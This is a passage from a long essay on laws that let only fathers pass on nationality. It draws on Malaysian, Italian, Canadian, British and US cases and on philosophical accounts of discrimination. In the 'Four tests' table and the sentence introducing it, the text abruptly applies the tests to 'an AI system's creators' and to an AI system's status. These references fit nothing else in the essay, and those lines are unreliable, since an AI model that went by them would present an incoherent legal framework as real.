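In September 2026 the Malaysian minister said that about 7,000 of some 50,000 outstanding citizenship applications had concerned children born abroad to Malaysian mothers, and that only a few hundred of these were still undecided. A year earlier he had told parliament that the government had approved 1,980 applications under Article 15(2) since the start of 2024 and rejected none, and that about a hundred new ones arrived each month. On these figures, a mother who applies today will probably succeed. But they do not show how long families in this large backlog waited for the citizenship that a Malaysian father's child gets without applying.

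Family Frontiers says in Free Malaysia Today's *No more delays, govt told on citizenship amendment* (2025) that mothers living abroad face a "burdensome and costly journey" back to Malaysia to secure their children's citizenship. The minister says that Malaysian missions abroad accept applications. Both may be true if families can apply at a mission but still have to return to Malaysia for the rest of the process. It is unclear from these statements how often mothers have to travel.

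The Human Rights Research Center's *The Temporal Lottery of Belonging* (2026) describes the harm to children who live in Malaysia without citizenship. They may have to pay international fees to attend school, cannot register at government clinics, and as adults cannot work legally or open a bank account. The article adds that if a mother abroad wants to leave a violent husband, her child may have no right to live in Malaysia, which gives the father an advantage in a custody dispute and gives her a reason to stay in the marriage.

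The mechanism is plausible, but the article is advocacy and reports no survey of families, so it cannot show how common any of this is. It also exaggerates in places. It says the old rule left a Malaysian mother's child born in Singapore or Bangkok stateless, but most such children would have their father's nationality. And it refers to hundreds of thousands of families with stateless children, then argues a few paragraphs later that relatively few people are affected.

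These rules also harm children who are not stateless. Unity Dow's younger children depended on their American father's residence permit to live in their home town. Under some laws, such children go through all of school as foreigners in their mother's country. In Saudi Arabia, a child born to a Saudi mother and a foreign father can apply for nationality only within a year of reaching adulthood, and must by then be a permanent resident, speak fluent Arabic and have no prison sentence of more than six months. In the Bahamas, a child born abroad to a Bahamian woman and her foreign husband can apply only between 18 and 21. In Nepal, UNHCR reports, the procedure for children of unknown fathers has been humiliating enough to deter some mothers from applying, so counts of applications there would understate the problem.

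### Why governments keep the rules

The demographic argument is prominent in Jordan and Lebanon, where many of the foreign husbands are Palestinian refugees. Officials there say giving the children nationality would settle the refugees permanently and weaken their claim to return. Lebanon also divides parliamentary seats and senior offices among religious communities, and some politicians fear that new citizens would upset the balance between them.

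These are serious concerns in both countries, and a government could reasonably want to know how many people a reform would add. But neither state applies the argument to men. If a Lebanese man marries a Palestinian refugee, their children are Lebanese, with the same effect on the population and on the refugees' claim. A state worried about numbers could set a residence condition for the children of all marriages between citizens and noncitizens, which would fit that aim better than excluding only the children whose citizen parent is their mother.

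In Malaysia the argument about numbers concerned children already born. The Human Rights Research Center reports that when members of parliament asked why the amendment would not cover them, the home ministry answered that this would "open the floodgates". The center counters that the group is finite, since everyone in it was born before a fixed date, and that the problem of checking old foreign birth certificates can be solved. The minister's figures support this reply, at least for children, since his ministry processed almost all of the 7,000 applications while still preparing the new rules. The number of adults who might apply is less certain.

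Governments also still cite the need to prevent dual nationality, but in Mauritania a rule has outlasted this reason. Children born there to Mauritanian mothers and foreign fathers may renounce their nationality shortly before adulthood, a provision legislators included to prevent dual nationality. The provision is still in the law, although Mauritania began to let its citizens keep a second nationality in 2021. A Mauritanian woman's child born abroad to a foreign father also still has to opt for her nationality in the year before adulthood, while a Mauritanian man's child has it from birth. Kiribati generally refuses nationality to children born there who acquire another one at birth. It makes an exception for anyone with an ancestor born in Kiribati before 1900, which must cover many citizens' children, and another for children whose father is a citizen. Orfield had objected to the same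 inconsistency between fathers and mothers in American law.

Some governments defend father-only nationality by appealing to religion or custom, as Malaysia did in its reservation to CEDAW. Yet Egypt, Algeria, Morocco, Tunisia, Indonesia and Bangladesh, all with large Muslim majorities, have changed their laws since 2003 to let mothers pass on nationality. Families there can still trace descent through fathers regardless of nationality law, much as Amissah said of the Batswana.

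## Children born before reform, and equality by withdrawal

Most legislatures that adopt equal transmission apply it only to later births, as Malaysia's will. Children already born stay as the old law left them, and so do many of their descendants, including some born long after the reform.

Suppose Clara and her brother Karl, both nationals of State X, emigrate to State Y and marry nationals of Y. Everyone born in Y is a national of Y. Until 1980, X lets only fathers pass on nationality. From then on, either parent can, however many generations are born abroad. Clara and Karl each have a child in 1950, a grandchild in 1985 and a great-grandchild in 2015. All these descendants are born in Y, and the children and grandchildren also marry people from Y.

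| Year of birth | Clara's descendant | Karl's descendant |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Y | X and Y |
| 1985 | Y | X and Y |
| 2015 | Y | X and Y |

Clara's grandchild was born in 1985, five years after the reform. By then any parent who was a national of X could pass that nationality on, but Clara's daughter was not a national, because only fathers could pass it on when she was born in 1950. Her child therefore did not get X's nationality and could not pass it on in 2015. Clara's and Karl's great-grandchildren still have different nationalities, even though the statute no longer mentions sex. If X stopped descent after one generation abroad, the difference would end sooner, because Karl's line would lose X's nationality too.

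Giving Clara's daughter nationality late does not necessarily help the daughter's own child. If the daughter registers as a national of X in 2005, her child, born in 1985, was still born to a foreigner. To help the child, X would have to treat the daughter as a national since birth or let the child apply separately.

Besides worrying about numbers and old records, legislatures may also limit reform to future births because some people already born might not want a second nationality, which could bring military service or cost them the one they have. That concern justifies requiring them to apply, but it doesn't justify excluding them. The American Act of 1934 covered only later births, and Congress did not give citizenship to the older children of American mothers until 1994, when the youngest of them was sixty.

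### Italy's 1948 line

The Italian ruling of 1983 applied retroactively only to births from 1 January 1948, when the constitution that the father-only rule conflicted with took effect. If an Italian woman and her foreign husband had one child in December 1947 and another in December 1948, only the younger was Italian.

The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for ordinary cases, found a way round this in its judgment 4466 of 2009 (summarised in Corte di cassazione 2026). The case concerned women who had lost their citizenship by marrying foreigners before 1948. The judges reasoned that such a woman's loss continued after 1948, when the constitution already required equality between spouses. She therefore regained her citizenship on 1 January 1948, and a child born to her before then also became a citizen and could pass citizenship on. Consulates kept applying the 1948 date, so these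 families had to sue.

In the example, this approach extends nationality to Clara's whole line. It treats her daughter as having been a national when the grandchild was born, without requiring anyone in between to have applied for it.

### Benner and the oath

Canada's 1947 citizenship law let a married Canadian father, but not a married Canadian mother, pass on citizenship to a child born abroad. According to a later judgment in the Federal Courts Reports, Parliament opened citizenship in 1977 to the mothers' children born before then. These children had to apply, pass a criminal record check and swear an oath of allegiance. The fathers' children were still citizens automatically, according to the Federal Courts Reports' account of Mark Benner's case in the lower court.

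Benner was born in the United States in 1962 to a Canadian mother and an American father. Officials refused his application for Canadian citizenship because he faced criminal charges, but the charges would not have mattered if his father had been the Canadian parent. The government argued that any discrimination had happened at his birth, more than twenty years before Canada's constitutional guarantee of equality took effect in 1985.

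In *Mark Donald Benner v. Secretary of State of Canada, et al* (1997), the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously rejected this argument. The judges held that being the child of a Canadian mother was a lasting condition rather than an event in 1962, and that the officials had discriminated when they turned Benner down. Italian judges used similar reasoning twelve years later. The government also argued that the law had wronged Benner's mother, if anyone, but the judges replied that it was his citizenship that depended on her sex. On public safety, they saw no reason to think that the children of Canadian mothers were more dangerous than those of Canadian fathers.

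The court quashed the refusal and removed the extra requirements. BCCLA (2007), a Canadian civil liberties association, concludes more broadly that people can challenge an old rule under the constitution if officials still apply it. That helps people who have a new decision to challenge. The mothers' children still had to apply for the nationality that fathers' children already had.

### Romein and the impossible condition

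Britain reformed its law in stages and left gaps between them. For five years after mothers gained equal rights in 1983, some children of citizens by descent could still register under the new Act, but only through their fathers. Britain entered a reservation to CEDAW in 1986 to protect this arrangement. The Home Secretary's 1979 registration policy ended at the close of 2000, when the last eligible children turned 18. Nothing replaced it until April 2003, when people born before 1983 gained a right to register through their mothers. At first this right covered only those born after 7 February 1961, who had been minors when the 1979 policy began, but Parliament removed that limit in 2009.

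The new provision required officials to assume that the old law had always allowed descent from a mother "in the same terms" as from a father. Shelley Romein applied under it in 2013, and the Home Office refused her because nobody had registered her birth at a British consulate. Her grandfather was born in the United Kingdom in 1905, her mother was born in South Africa and was British by descent, and Romein was born in the United States in 1978. Under the old law, a father who was British by descent could usually pass on citizenship to a child born in a foreign country only if someone registered the birth at a consulate, normally within a year. Romein's mother had asked the consulate in Johannesburg about this while pregnant, and staff told her, correctly, that her child would not be eligible.

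Lord Sumption, writing for all five judges in the UK Supreme Court's *The Advocate General for Scotland v Romein* (2018), considered three ways out:

- **Imagine that the consulate had registered her.** The Scottish appeal judges had largely done this. But the statute forbade officials to assume that anyone had met the registration requirement. It would also have led them into guesswork about what parents would have done under a law that did not exist. Another applicant could say that her mother would have travelled to a British territory to give birth.
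- **Keep the condition.** This was the government's reading. It would have helped only the few people whom consulates had registered by mistake or in defiance of the rules.
- **Drop the condition for claims through mothers.** Sumption chose this, because applying the condition "would make nonsense" of the assumption that mothers could always pass on citizenship.

The government objected that this favoured mothers' children over fathers' children whose parents had missed the deadline. Sumption answered that the old discrimination was between the parents, and that Parliament was only correcting its effects on the children. That is a fair answer, though the difference in treatment is real. A man whose British father never registered him has no remedy, yet some of the mothers would not have registered their children either, given the chance. Nobody can now tell which mothers those were, and the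 government's alternative was to exclude nearly all the mothers' children.

Vassiliou, who worked at the firm that acted for Romein, says in *Landmark Supreme Court decision overrules historic gender discrimination in British citizenship* that the ruling opened citizenship by "double descent", through a parent who was also born abroad, to all children born to British women between 1949 and 1983. "All" is slightly too broad, because an applicant must also show that, had she been a citizen, she would have had the right to live in the United Kingdom just before 1983. Registration also takes effect only from the date it is granted, so registering at forty does not help a child the applicant had abroad at thirty.

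### The Italian limits of 2025

The Italian repair reached much further and applied to a far larger diaspora. More than sixteen and a half million Italians emigrated between 1876 and 1925, over half of them to the Americas, where their children usually gained another nationality by birth. Italy set no limit on the number of generations through which citizenship could pass. The government estimates that there are now over 60 million descendants of Italians. Pending court cases about citizenship rose from 23,654 in 2022 to 61,628 in 2024, and one case can cover several people. The Constitutional Court counts the rulings of 1975, 1983 and 2009 among the reasons dual citizenship had doubled, since they let Italians claim citizenship through women as well as men.

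On 28 March 2025 the government issued an emergency decree, which Parliament made permanent in May with changes. The law treats a person born abroad who has another citizenship as never having been Italian, even if the birth came before the decree. There are exceptions for anyone who meets one of these conditions:

- The person applied for recognition, or had an appointment to apply, by 27 March 2025.
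- A parent or grandparent is, or was at death, exclusively an Italian citizen.
- A parent lived in Italy for two continuous years after becoming a citizen and before the child's birth.

The March version had required a parent or grandparent born in Italy. In *Neither Soil, Nor Blood, Nor Money*, Strumia (2025) argues that Parliament turned a legitimate test of connection into a penalty for dual citizenship. She predicts convoluted checks on whether parents and grandparents hold other nationalities, and that people will try to hide or give up inconvenient ones.

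The condition also probably affects the sexes unequally, though it looks neutral. An Italian woman who married a British man in 1938 automatically became British. If the 2009 judgment restores her Italian citizenship, she has two citizenships, and her grandchildren cannot claim Italian citizenship through her. Her brother could marry a British woman and remain only Italian for life. Britain gave up dependent nationality in 1949, but it can still determine which of the siblings' grandchildren are Italian.

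Eight Venezuelans challenged the limits in a court in Turin. They descended from a man born in that city in 1837, through a line that included a woman who had a child before 1948. A court in Rome had recognised other members of the family in 2023. The eight filed their case on 28 March 2025, one day after the deadline.

The Corte costituzionale's *Sentenza 63/2026* (2026) upheld the limits. The judges accepted that the law was retroactive, but not that it revoked anyone's citizenship, because it spared everyone whom Italy had already recognised. They reasoned that people who had never sought recognition had less to lose, since they had never been able to use their rights, and weighed that loss against the state's interest in a real link between citizens and the country. They also held that limiting only future births would have left the problem practically untouched. Clara's family shows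 from the other side how past descent rules keep producing nationals, and non-nationals, until someone changes their effects on people already born.

The argument from inaction is weaker for maternal lines. For generations, a man's descendants could ask a consulate for recognition, but descendants whose line ran through a woman's child born before 1948 had no route until 2009, and the one they got then was expensive. The article *Cittadinanza iure sanguinis e diritto dell'Unione* criticises the judgment on more general grounds, including the weight it puts on official recognition and the lack of any individual assessment or real transitional period.

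A court in Brescia recognised one child's mother as Italian on 11 April 2025, but under the new law the child, whom the Corte costituzionale identifies only by initials, was never Italian. Parents in her position can still make a declaration for a minor child until May 2029, but the child then becomes a citizen only from that point. His is one of two cases in which the Corte costituzionale decided in July to consult the EU Court of Justice, since an Italian citizen is also an EU citizen. The judges announced this in *Rinvio pregiudiziale interpretativo alla Corte di giustizia in ordine alla preclusione originaria* (2026), where they repeated that they thought the limits compatible with EU law.

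### What the Monasterios judgment decided

Three days later the Court of Cassation published a judgment that favoured descendants, on a different point. Rina Laveder, born near Belluno in 1923, emigrated to Venezuela and married a Venezuelan, Pedro José Monasterios. Their son Gustavo Alfredo was born there in May 1946, which made him Venezuelan. In March 1954, when he was seven, his mother became a Venezuelan citizen and lost her Italian citizenship. The dispute was over whether he lost his Italian citizenship when she lost hers.

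Two articles of the 1912 nationality law conflicted. Under Article 7, an Italian born abroad with a second nationality kept the Italian one unless he renounced it as an adult. Under Article 12, the minor children of a parent who lost Italian citizenship became foreigners if they lived with that parent and "acquired" a foreign nationality. For most of a century, officials had applied Article 7 to children like Gustavo Alfredo. In 2023 and 2024, a smaller panel of the Court of Cassation gave priority to Article 12. It reasoned that legislators in 1912 wanted a family to have one nationality, and that the head of the family decided for everyone. A Rome court had recognised Gustavo Alfredo's brother in 2016, but judges in the same city rejected the claims of Gustavo Alfredo and his sons in 2021 and 2023.

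The full Corte di cassazione sided with the family. A child who is Venezuelan from birth does not acquire that nationality when his mother naturalises, so Article 12 does not apply to him. The court read the article as a safeguard against statelessness, under which a child with only Italian citizenship keeps it unless he gains another. In August the interior ministry acknowledged in a circular (Ministero dell'Interno, 2026) that the judgment had overturned the stricter reading.

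Gustavo Alfredo was born before 1948 to an Italian mother and a foreign father, so the family's claim that he was Italian in the first place rested on the rulings of 1983 and 2009. The judges followed those rulings and did not create a new right to citizenship through the mother. They added that if a mother can pass on citizenship as a father can, then her naturalisation can also make her child lose it where Article 12 applies, as a father's can.

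In *It's about equality*, Buckley (2026) reports that the stricter reading had ended the hopes of hundreds of thousands of descendants, and that Gustavo Alfredo's son found out the next day that he was Italian. Formally, though, the case went back to the Rome appeal court, which must apply the new principles. The family had sued well before March 2025, so the new limits did not apply to it. A grandchild of Laveder's who applied for the first time today would win the argument about 1954 but probably still fail, because Laveder was not exclusively Italian when she died.

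### Morales-Santana

American law had an inequality that favoured women. An American who has a child abroad with a foreigner must have spent a certain time in the United States before the birth to pass on citizenship. From 1952 the law required much less time of unmarried mothers than of anyone else.

| The American parent | Births from December 1952 | Births from November 1986 | Births from 12 June 2017 |
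|---|---|---|---|
| Married mother or father | 10 years, 5 of them after turning 14 | 5 years, 2 of them after turning 14 | 5 years, 2 of them after turning 14 |
| Unmarried father | 10 years, 5 of them after turning 14 | 5 years, 2 of them after turning 14 | 5 years, 2 of them after turning 14 |
| Unmarried mother | 1 continuous year | 1 continuous year | 5 years, 2 of them after turning 14 |

José Morales, an American citizen, grew up in Puerto Rico and left for a job in the Dominican Republic twenty days before he turned nineteen. That left him just short of the five years in the United States after age fourteen that he needed to pass on his citizenship. His son, Luis Morales-Santana, was born in the Dominican Republic in 1962, before his parents married, and moved to the United States at thirteen. When the government tried to deport the son in 2000, he claimed citizenship through his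 father. An unmarried American mother with the same history could have passed on her citizenship with years to spare.

In *Sessions v. Morales-Santana* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the difference was unconstitutional. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg traced it to the old assumption that an unmarried mother is her child's natural guardian and an unmarried father will have little to do with the child. The government argued that the shorter period protected unmarried mothers' children from statelessness. Ginsburg found little evidence that Congress had this in mind, and pointed out that unmarried fathers' children could be stateless too. The Court had let Congress demand proof of paternity from unmarried fathers in *Nguyen v. INS* (2001), but that ruling did not help the government because a parent's years of residence are not evidence of paternity.

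Morales-Santana wanted the one-year rule to apply to fathers as well. Ginsburg agreed that courts usually cure unequal treatment by extending the benefit, but here the benefit was an exception to a general rule. If every unmarried parent needed only one year, married parents would face a much longer requirement than unmarried ones, and Ginsburg did not believe Congress would have accepted that. She also did not think the Court could make the exception the rule for everyone. Until Congress chose a uniform period, the longer one would also apply to unmarried mothers, but only for future births. Children who were already citizens through their mothers kept their citizenship, and Morales-Santana was denied the relief he had sought.

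Critics called this a "mean remedy". Morales-Santana had proved discrimination, and the result was worse treatment for women who were not part of the case. Few people will bother to sue if they expect that result. The change also makes statelessness more likely. A mother under sixteen can't have spent two years in the United States after turning fourteen, so however long she has lived there, she cannot pass on citizenship to a child she has abroad with a foreigner. If the father is unknown and the country of birth does not grant citizenship, the child is stateless. Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito thought the Court should not have ruled on equality once it decided that it could not give Morales-Santana what he asked for.

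Ginsburg's point about married parents is a good one that her critics need to answer. They might answer that the Court could have kept the shorter period for mothers while giving Congress a deadline. The Bundestag needed only months to write a new rule after the German ruling of 1974, whereas Congress has still not replaced the supposedly interim rule.

### Whether to extend or remove

A one-year rule for everyone, a five-year rule for everyone, and no nationality by descent at all would each treat mothers and fathers alike. A state could therefore achieve equality by withdrawing rights instead of extending them. Margery Corbett Ashby's condition for signing the women's report of 1931 guarded against this danger.

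The choice between extending a right and removing it therefore needs another reason. The German and Italian judges had one, because parents have an interest in sharing a citizenship with their children, and a rule that excluded both parents would have harmed that interest for mothers and fathers alike. Avoiding statelessness is another reason to extend the right, and it is a strong one for the child of a fifteen-year-old American mother and an unknown father. It would not have helped Morales-Santana, who was a Dominican citizen from birth. His best argument was that he had lived in the United States since he was thirteen, but the law of descent took no account of that.

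## What made the father-only rule arbitrary

Every descent rule excludes somebody. A rule that counts both parents still leaves out grandparents, step-parents and an aunt who does most of the childcare, and hardly anyone calls that discrimination. Excluding some people was therefore not enough to make the father-only rule arbitrary. As Lippert-Rasmussen (2025) points out in *Wrongful Discrimination*, to discriminate in the broadest sense is only to differentiate, which wrongs nobody. Different treatment is suspect when people receive it because they belong to different "socially salient" groups, roughly those that affect how people deal with one another in many areas of life. The sexes are socially salient groups, while people with long toenails, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, typically are not.

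The father-only rule also had reasons behind it, which governments had given for more than a century and the Tokyo District Court found sufficient in 1981. If the rule was arbitrary, it was because those reasons did not justify excluding mothers. There are at least four explanations of why they did not, and each covers a case that the others cover poorly.

### A trait with no bearing on parenthood

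The simplest explanation is that a parent's sex is irrelevant to the reason states grant nationality by descent. They grant it because the child has a parent who is a national, and a mother can meet that condition as fully as a father can.

Suppose that all states want each child to have a single nationality, so each child takes the nationality of the parent whose birthday comes earlier in the year, unless that would leave the child stateless. This rule achieves its aim in almost every family, leaves no child without a nationality and insults nobody. But a mother born in December could still ask why her husband counts because he was born in January, and the state could answer only that it had to pick someone. The only explanation for her complaint is that birthdays are irrelevant to nationality.

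Irrelevance is a fairly mild complaint, though. If a state must choose one parent, tossing a coin is fair, and choosing by birthday is much the same. The father-only rule relied on an equally irrelevant trait, but the same half of the population lost every time. Irrelevance alone doesn't explain why that is so much worse.

### A poor proxy

Many defenders of the father-only rule used a parent's sex as a proxy, an easily checked trait that stands in for one that is harder to check. They did not claim that sex mattered in itself. Wilbur Carr of the State Department, for example, argued that an American woman's children would take on the character of her foreign husband's country. He cared about where the children would belong, and he used the father's nationality to guess.

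States can hardly manage without proxies. A voting age of eighteen is a proxy for maturity, although some sixteen-year-olds are more mature than some adults. A proxy becomes objectionable when it is often wrong, or when officials could easily check what it stands for. For example, officials could easily have checked that Unity Dow's children lived in Botswana.

The West German reform of 1975 shows why this explanation is needed. It still excluded unmarried fathers, on the assumption that their children usually had social ties only with their mothers. Social ties are relevant to nationality, and in 1974 a parent's sex was probably a fair guide to them. The child normally had the mother's nationality, and nobody supposes that German law ranked men below women. The rule was wrong because it also excluded unmarried fathers who did have social ties with their children.

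### Harm to the child

Another explanation is that the father-only rule harmed children. It left the Shapiro girl in Japan with no nationality. Lippert-Rasmussen lists harm among the three main accounts of what makes group discrimination wrong, and the philosopher Thomsen remarks that few people will deny that causing harm is morally bad.

The law distinguished between parents, but much of the harm fell on their children, sons and daughters alike. Under the Stanford Encyclopedia's definition, discrimination has to disadvantage or wrong the people at whom it is directed, so a lawyer could argue that only the mother suffered sex discrimination. Canada's government made much the same argument about Mark Benner's mother and lost. Whatever the harm to the children is called, a legislature deciding who gets a nationality ought to consider how the rule affects them.

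A rule can leave a child stateless even if it treats mothers and fathers identically. For example, a baby born in Japan to two British citizens by descent has no nationality until someone registers the birth. Britain's limit on descent is relevant to a family's connection with the country, and if this couple have lost touch with Britain, it fits their case. The limit demeans nobody, but it still leaves the baby stateless.

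But harm to children cannot fully explain what made the rule arbitrary. A child born and raised in Paris in the 1970s to an Italian mother and a French father was French and may never have missed being Italian. The Italian Constitutional Court nevertheless held in 1983 that the law had treated such mothers unequally.

### Wives as legal inferiors

In that Parisian family, the birthday rule could have made the child French, as the father-only rule did. Both rules use an irrelevant trait. Most people would still think the father-only rule worse, because it belonged to a body of law that placed wives under their husbands' authority.

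The other two accounts on Lippert-Rasmussen's list, disrespect and social relations of inequality, try to capture this. Disrespect concerns the attitude behind a law or the message it sends. The philosopher Deborah Hellman defends the best-known version of the message view, that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people. Thomsen considers the arguments against that view overwhelming. One difficulty is that the message depends partly on the audience. In 1900 many wives probably took for granted a rule that their granddaughters would have found insulting, and it would be strange if the rule had wronged only the granddaughters.

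An account based on unequal relations avoids this difficulty because it concerns the positions people occupy. A Lebanese minister may keep the father-only rule purely out of worry about the number of Palestinian refugees, without thinking less of Lebanese women. But a Lebanese woman with a foreign husband still cannot secure her child's right to live in Lebanon, while her brother can secure it for his.

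### Four tests

Each explanation can be used to test a rule that lets only some of a child's parents, or only some of an AI system's creators, pass on nationality.

| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Does the rule choose a parent or creator for what that party did or owes, or for a trait unconnected with either? |
| Fit | Does the reason given for the rule hold in individual cases, and could a less exclusive rule serve it as well? |
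| Effect | What does the rule do to the child, or to the AI system whose status is being decided? |
| Standing | Does the rule treat the excluded party as a legal inferior, or help to keep it one? |

The phrase "did or owes" reflects two reasons parents matter to a child's nationality, which are that they brought the child into existence or adopted it, and that they are responsible for its care. The test of fit has a second half because a proxy is a guess, and a guess is harder to excuse when a fairer method would work. The test of standing has two halves because a rule can keep people in a lower position even when the legislators who maintain it intend no disrespect.

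The father-only rule failed all four tests, so people who disagree about what makes discrimination wrong can still agree about that rule. Rules that fail only one test are harder to judge, and counting failures is not enough. The birthday rule fails the test of relevance and might be tolerable if states had to choose one parent. Leaving a child stateless fails only the test of effect but is much more serious.

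These are moral tests, and a court might not apply them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view that antidiscrimination law is a tool for preventing harm or pursuing other public goals, and need not match ordinary moral ideas about discrimination. A rule could therefore fail the test of relevance and still be lawful.

### Nguyen v. INS

Only mothers give birth, and the strongest modern defence of treating mothers and fathers differently relies on that fact. The U.S. Supreme Court made that defence in *Tuan Anh Nguyen et al. v. Immigration and Naturalization Service* (2001), when it upheld by five votes to four a law that required more of unmarried fathers than of unmarried mothers.

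Nguyen was born in Saigon in September 1969. His father, Joseph Boulais, was an American working there for a company, and his mother was Vietnamese. They never married. After they separated, Nguyen lived for a time with the family of his father's new girlfriend. He came to the United States in June 1975, and Boulais raised him in Texas. At twenty-two he pleaded guilty to two counts of sexual assault on a child, and three years later the government began proceedings to deport him. He first testified that he was Vietnamese, but later claimed American citizenship through his father.

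As in *Morales-Santana*, an unmarried American father had to meet a longer residence requirement than an unmarried mother. He had to provide "clear and convincing" evidence that he was the child's biological father. Before the child turned eighteen, one of three further things also had to happen:

- The child became legitimate under the law of the place where the child lived.
- The father acknowledged paternity in writing and under oath.
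- A court ruled that he was the father.

Boulais did none of these in time. He obtained a court order in 1998, after a DNA test put the probability of his paternity at 99.98 per cent, but by then his son was twenty-eight.

Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, gave two reasons for the extra step. One was proof of parentage. Witnesses see a mother give birth, and hospital records usually name her, but a father need not be there, and his presence would not prove that the child was his. Kennedy called identical wording for both parents "hollow neutrality." Even if Congress required every parent to prove parenthood, mothers would normally have proof from the birth itself, while some fathers would still have to take extra steps.

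Kennedy's other reason was that a parent and child should at least have an opportunity to form a real relationship, which would connect the child to the United States. A mother necessarily knows that her child exists, but a father may not, and Kennedy was thinking particularly of soldiers. In 1969 the United States had about 3.5 million people on active military duty, fewer than 40,000 of them women, and more than a million served abroad. A DNA test would not meet this concern, because a laboratory can establish paternity from a few strands of hair without the father's knowledge. Kennedy added that the burden on fathers was small, since they could sign a sworn statement on the day of the birth or at any time in the next eighteen years.

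In her dissent, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor pointed out that a separate clause of the law, which Nguyen did not challenge, already required clear and convincing evidence of the biological tie. The extra step added little, and a father's sworn statement proves almost nothing about biology. She also did not accept that motherhood is always easy to prove to an immigration official years later, since birth certificates get lost and some are never issued. Congress could ask both parents for proof. Even if mothers usually found it easier to provide, American constitutional law treats a neutral rule with unequal effects much more leniently than a rule that names a sex.

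O'Connor also suggested a sex-neutral test for the relationship between parent and child. Congress could require that the parent was present at the birth or knew about it, or that parent and child had regular contact. The existing law treated a father who had been in the delivery room differently from the mother beside him, although both had the same opportunity to know the child. A child with an absent father, meanwhile, could meet the law's requirements by winning a paternity ruling over his objections. Nguyen's father had raised him, and Nguyen apparently had no relationship with his mother. O'Connor accepted that a generalisation about the sexes may be true of most people, but she thought the law should not rely on it when a more accurate test was available.

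The government also argued that the law prevented statelessness. FindLaw's *Sex Discrimination at Our Borders* explains that in many countries that rely on descent, an unmarried woman's child takes her nationality. A child born there to an American father therefore gets the mother's nationality, but a child born there to an American mother may have none unless the United States provides it. O'Connor replied that this might explain the shorter residence requirement for mothers, which was not in dispute, but not the extra step required of fathers.

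She also suspected that an older idea lay behind the law. In 1932 Burnita Shelton Matthews, asking Congress for a citizenship law that ignored sex, had testified that the mother of an illegitimate child became the only recognised parent, while the father was "put safely in the background". The rule made it easier for unmarried mothers to pass on citizenship, but it belonged to a system that left them with the work and cost of bringing up the child. So a rule may raise a problem of standing even for the people it appears to favour.

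O'Connor is more persuasive about relationships, but the question of proof is closer. A difference in role can justify a difference in law if it exists in the individual case and bears on the law's purpose, and if the law requires no more than is needed to make up for it. The difference in proof nearly meets these conditions. Birth normally identifies the mother and not the father, and a state that grants nationality by descent has to know who the parents are, so it can reasonably ask an unmarried father for evidence. Rejecting conclusive evidence because it arrived after the child's eighteenth birthday is much less reasonable. The difference in opportunity to form a relationship does not even exist in every case, as Boulais's many years with his son showed.

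None of this supports the father-only rule. If childbirth justifies preferring one parent, it justifies preferring the mother. The American law is also much easier to defend because it let an unmarried father qualify by taking a simple step, whereas a married mother under a father-only rule could do nothing to qualify while the marriage lasted.

### Whether descent itself is arbitrary

A more radical critic could reject nationality by descent altogether, since no child chooses its parents. In *Bloodlines and Belonging*, the political scientist Dumbrava concedes that descent is easy to administer and helps to prevent statelessness, but he proposes abandoning it anyway. His essay opens a debate collected by the political theorist Bauböck (2018) in *Debating Transformations of National Citizenship*.

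Dumbrava thinks citizenship by descent is tainted by ethnic nationalism. In 2011, for example, Greece's Council of State halted a plan for citizenship by birthplace, saying that departing from descent would lead to the "decay of the nation". He also thinks descent works badly for modern families. In 2007 a Japanese couple hired a surrogate in India, who carried an embryo made from the husband's sperm and a donor's egg. The couple divorced a month before the birth. The baby, Manji, had a genetic mother, a surrogate mother and an intended mother, but no obvious legal mother. Japan refused her a passport, and she eventually left India with a certificate that described her as stateless.

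Dumbrava also argues that citizenship by descent is unnecessary. States could give citizens' children full rights to migrate with their parents, or create a universal legal status for children that did not depend on anyone's nationality. Full citizenship could wait until a young person had shown the attitudes and skills it requires. He thinks that making citizenship depend on parents leaves children vulnerable to their parents' legal status and reproductive choices.

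Jannis Panagiotidis, another contributor to the volume, objects to the argument from history because descent from a citizen is different from ethnic descent. Before the Nazis came to power, German Jews passed on their German citizenship in the same way as other Germans. In his rejoinder, Dumbrava accepts the distinction but says that politicians often blur it deliberately, as when states restore citizenship to the descendants of people in lost territories. That is a reason to watch how a state uses citizenship by descent, but a weak reason to abolish it everywhere.

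Bauböck accepts much of what Dumbrava says about blood but rejects his conclusion. He would replace *ius sanguinis* with *ius filiationis*, under which nationality follows legal parentage, whether or not parent and child share genes. The law already works this way for adopted children. Bauböck would extend the principle to the people who bring up a child, and apply it alongside nationality by birth on the territory. Abrams, in *No More Blood* (2018), similarly argues that the main fault of nationality by descent is its emphasis on genes, rather than its use of the parent–child relationship.

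Bauböck argues that citizenship by descent is necessary because young children have to go where their parents go. A separate right to migrate would be less secure, because only citizenship obliges a state to admit someone unconditionally. He is also puzzled by the complaint that birth is a matter of chance, since a person's existence depends on the same chance. He instead finds it arbitrary that some nationalities bring much better opportunities than others, and he would address that inequality directly.

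His proposal has a weakness, as Collins, the historian of the American rules, points out. If nationality depends on who looks after a child, officials get another ground for refusing it. An unmarried father whom immigration law keeps in another country may never be able to become a main carer, and a father who wants to avoid his responsibilities could do so by staying away. Collins would therefore also count anyone whom the law can hold responsible for the child's care or support. This seems sensible, because it would have covered fathers like Boulais whether or not they had filled in a form.

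By the end of the debate, Dumbrava has moved some way towards his critics and favours provisional descent, in which a child takes its parents' nationality at birth and loses it on reaching adulthood if it has no genuine link with the country. Anyone who would otherwise be stateless would keep the legal status but not the political rights. He supports provisional descent because he thinks parents and children have an interest in taking part in the same political community over time. The German and Italian constitutional courts had relied on much the same interest when they extended descent to mothers.

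### Equal transmission without a full defence of descent

Even someone unconvinced by Bauböck can support equal transmission. If a state gives nationality to a man's child because he is a national, it needs a reason not to do the same for a woman's child. Doubts about citizenship by descent are not such a reason, because they apply equally to fathers, though they could support abolishing or limiting it for everyone. In *Genovese v. Malta* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights found discrimination against a child born outside marriage. Dumbrava similarly observes that Malta could have ended that discrimination by abolishing citizenship by descent altogether.

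Letting mothers pass on nationality extends a privilege that perhaps nobody should inherit, which is uncomfortable. A person who wants to abolish hereditary titles may not much care whether daughters can inherit them. But every child needs a nationality, unlike a title. If a child would otherwise be stateless, or a foreigner in the only home it knows, the case for letting the mother pass on hers is very strong and does not have to wait for a better system. The comparison with titles is closer for a great-grandchild abroad who would gain a third passport, and a generational limit that applies to men and women alike is easier to defend there.

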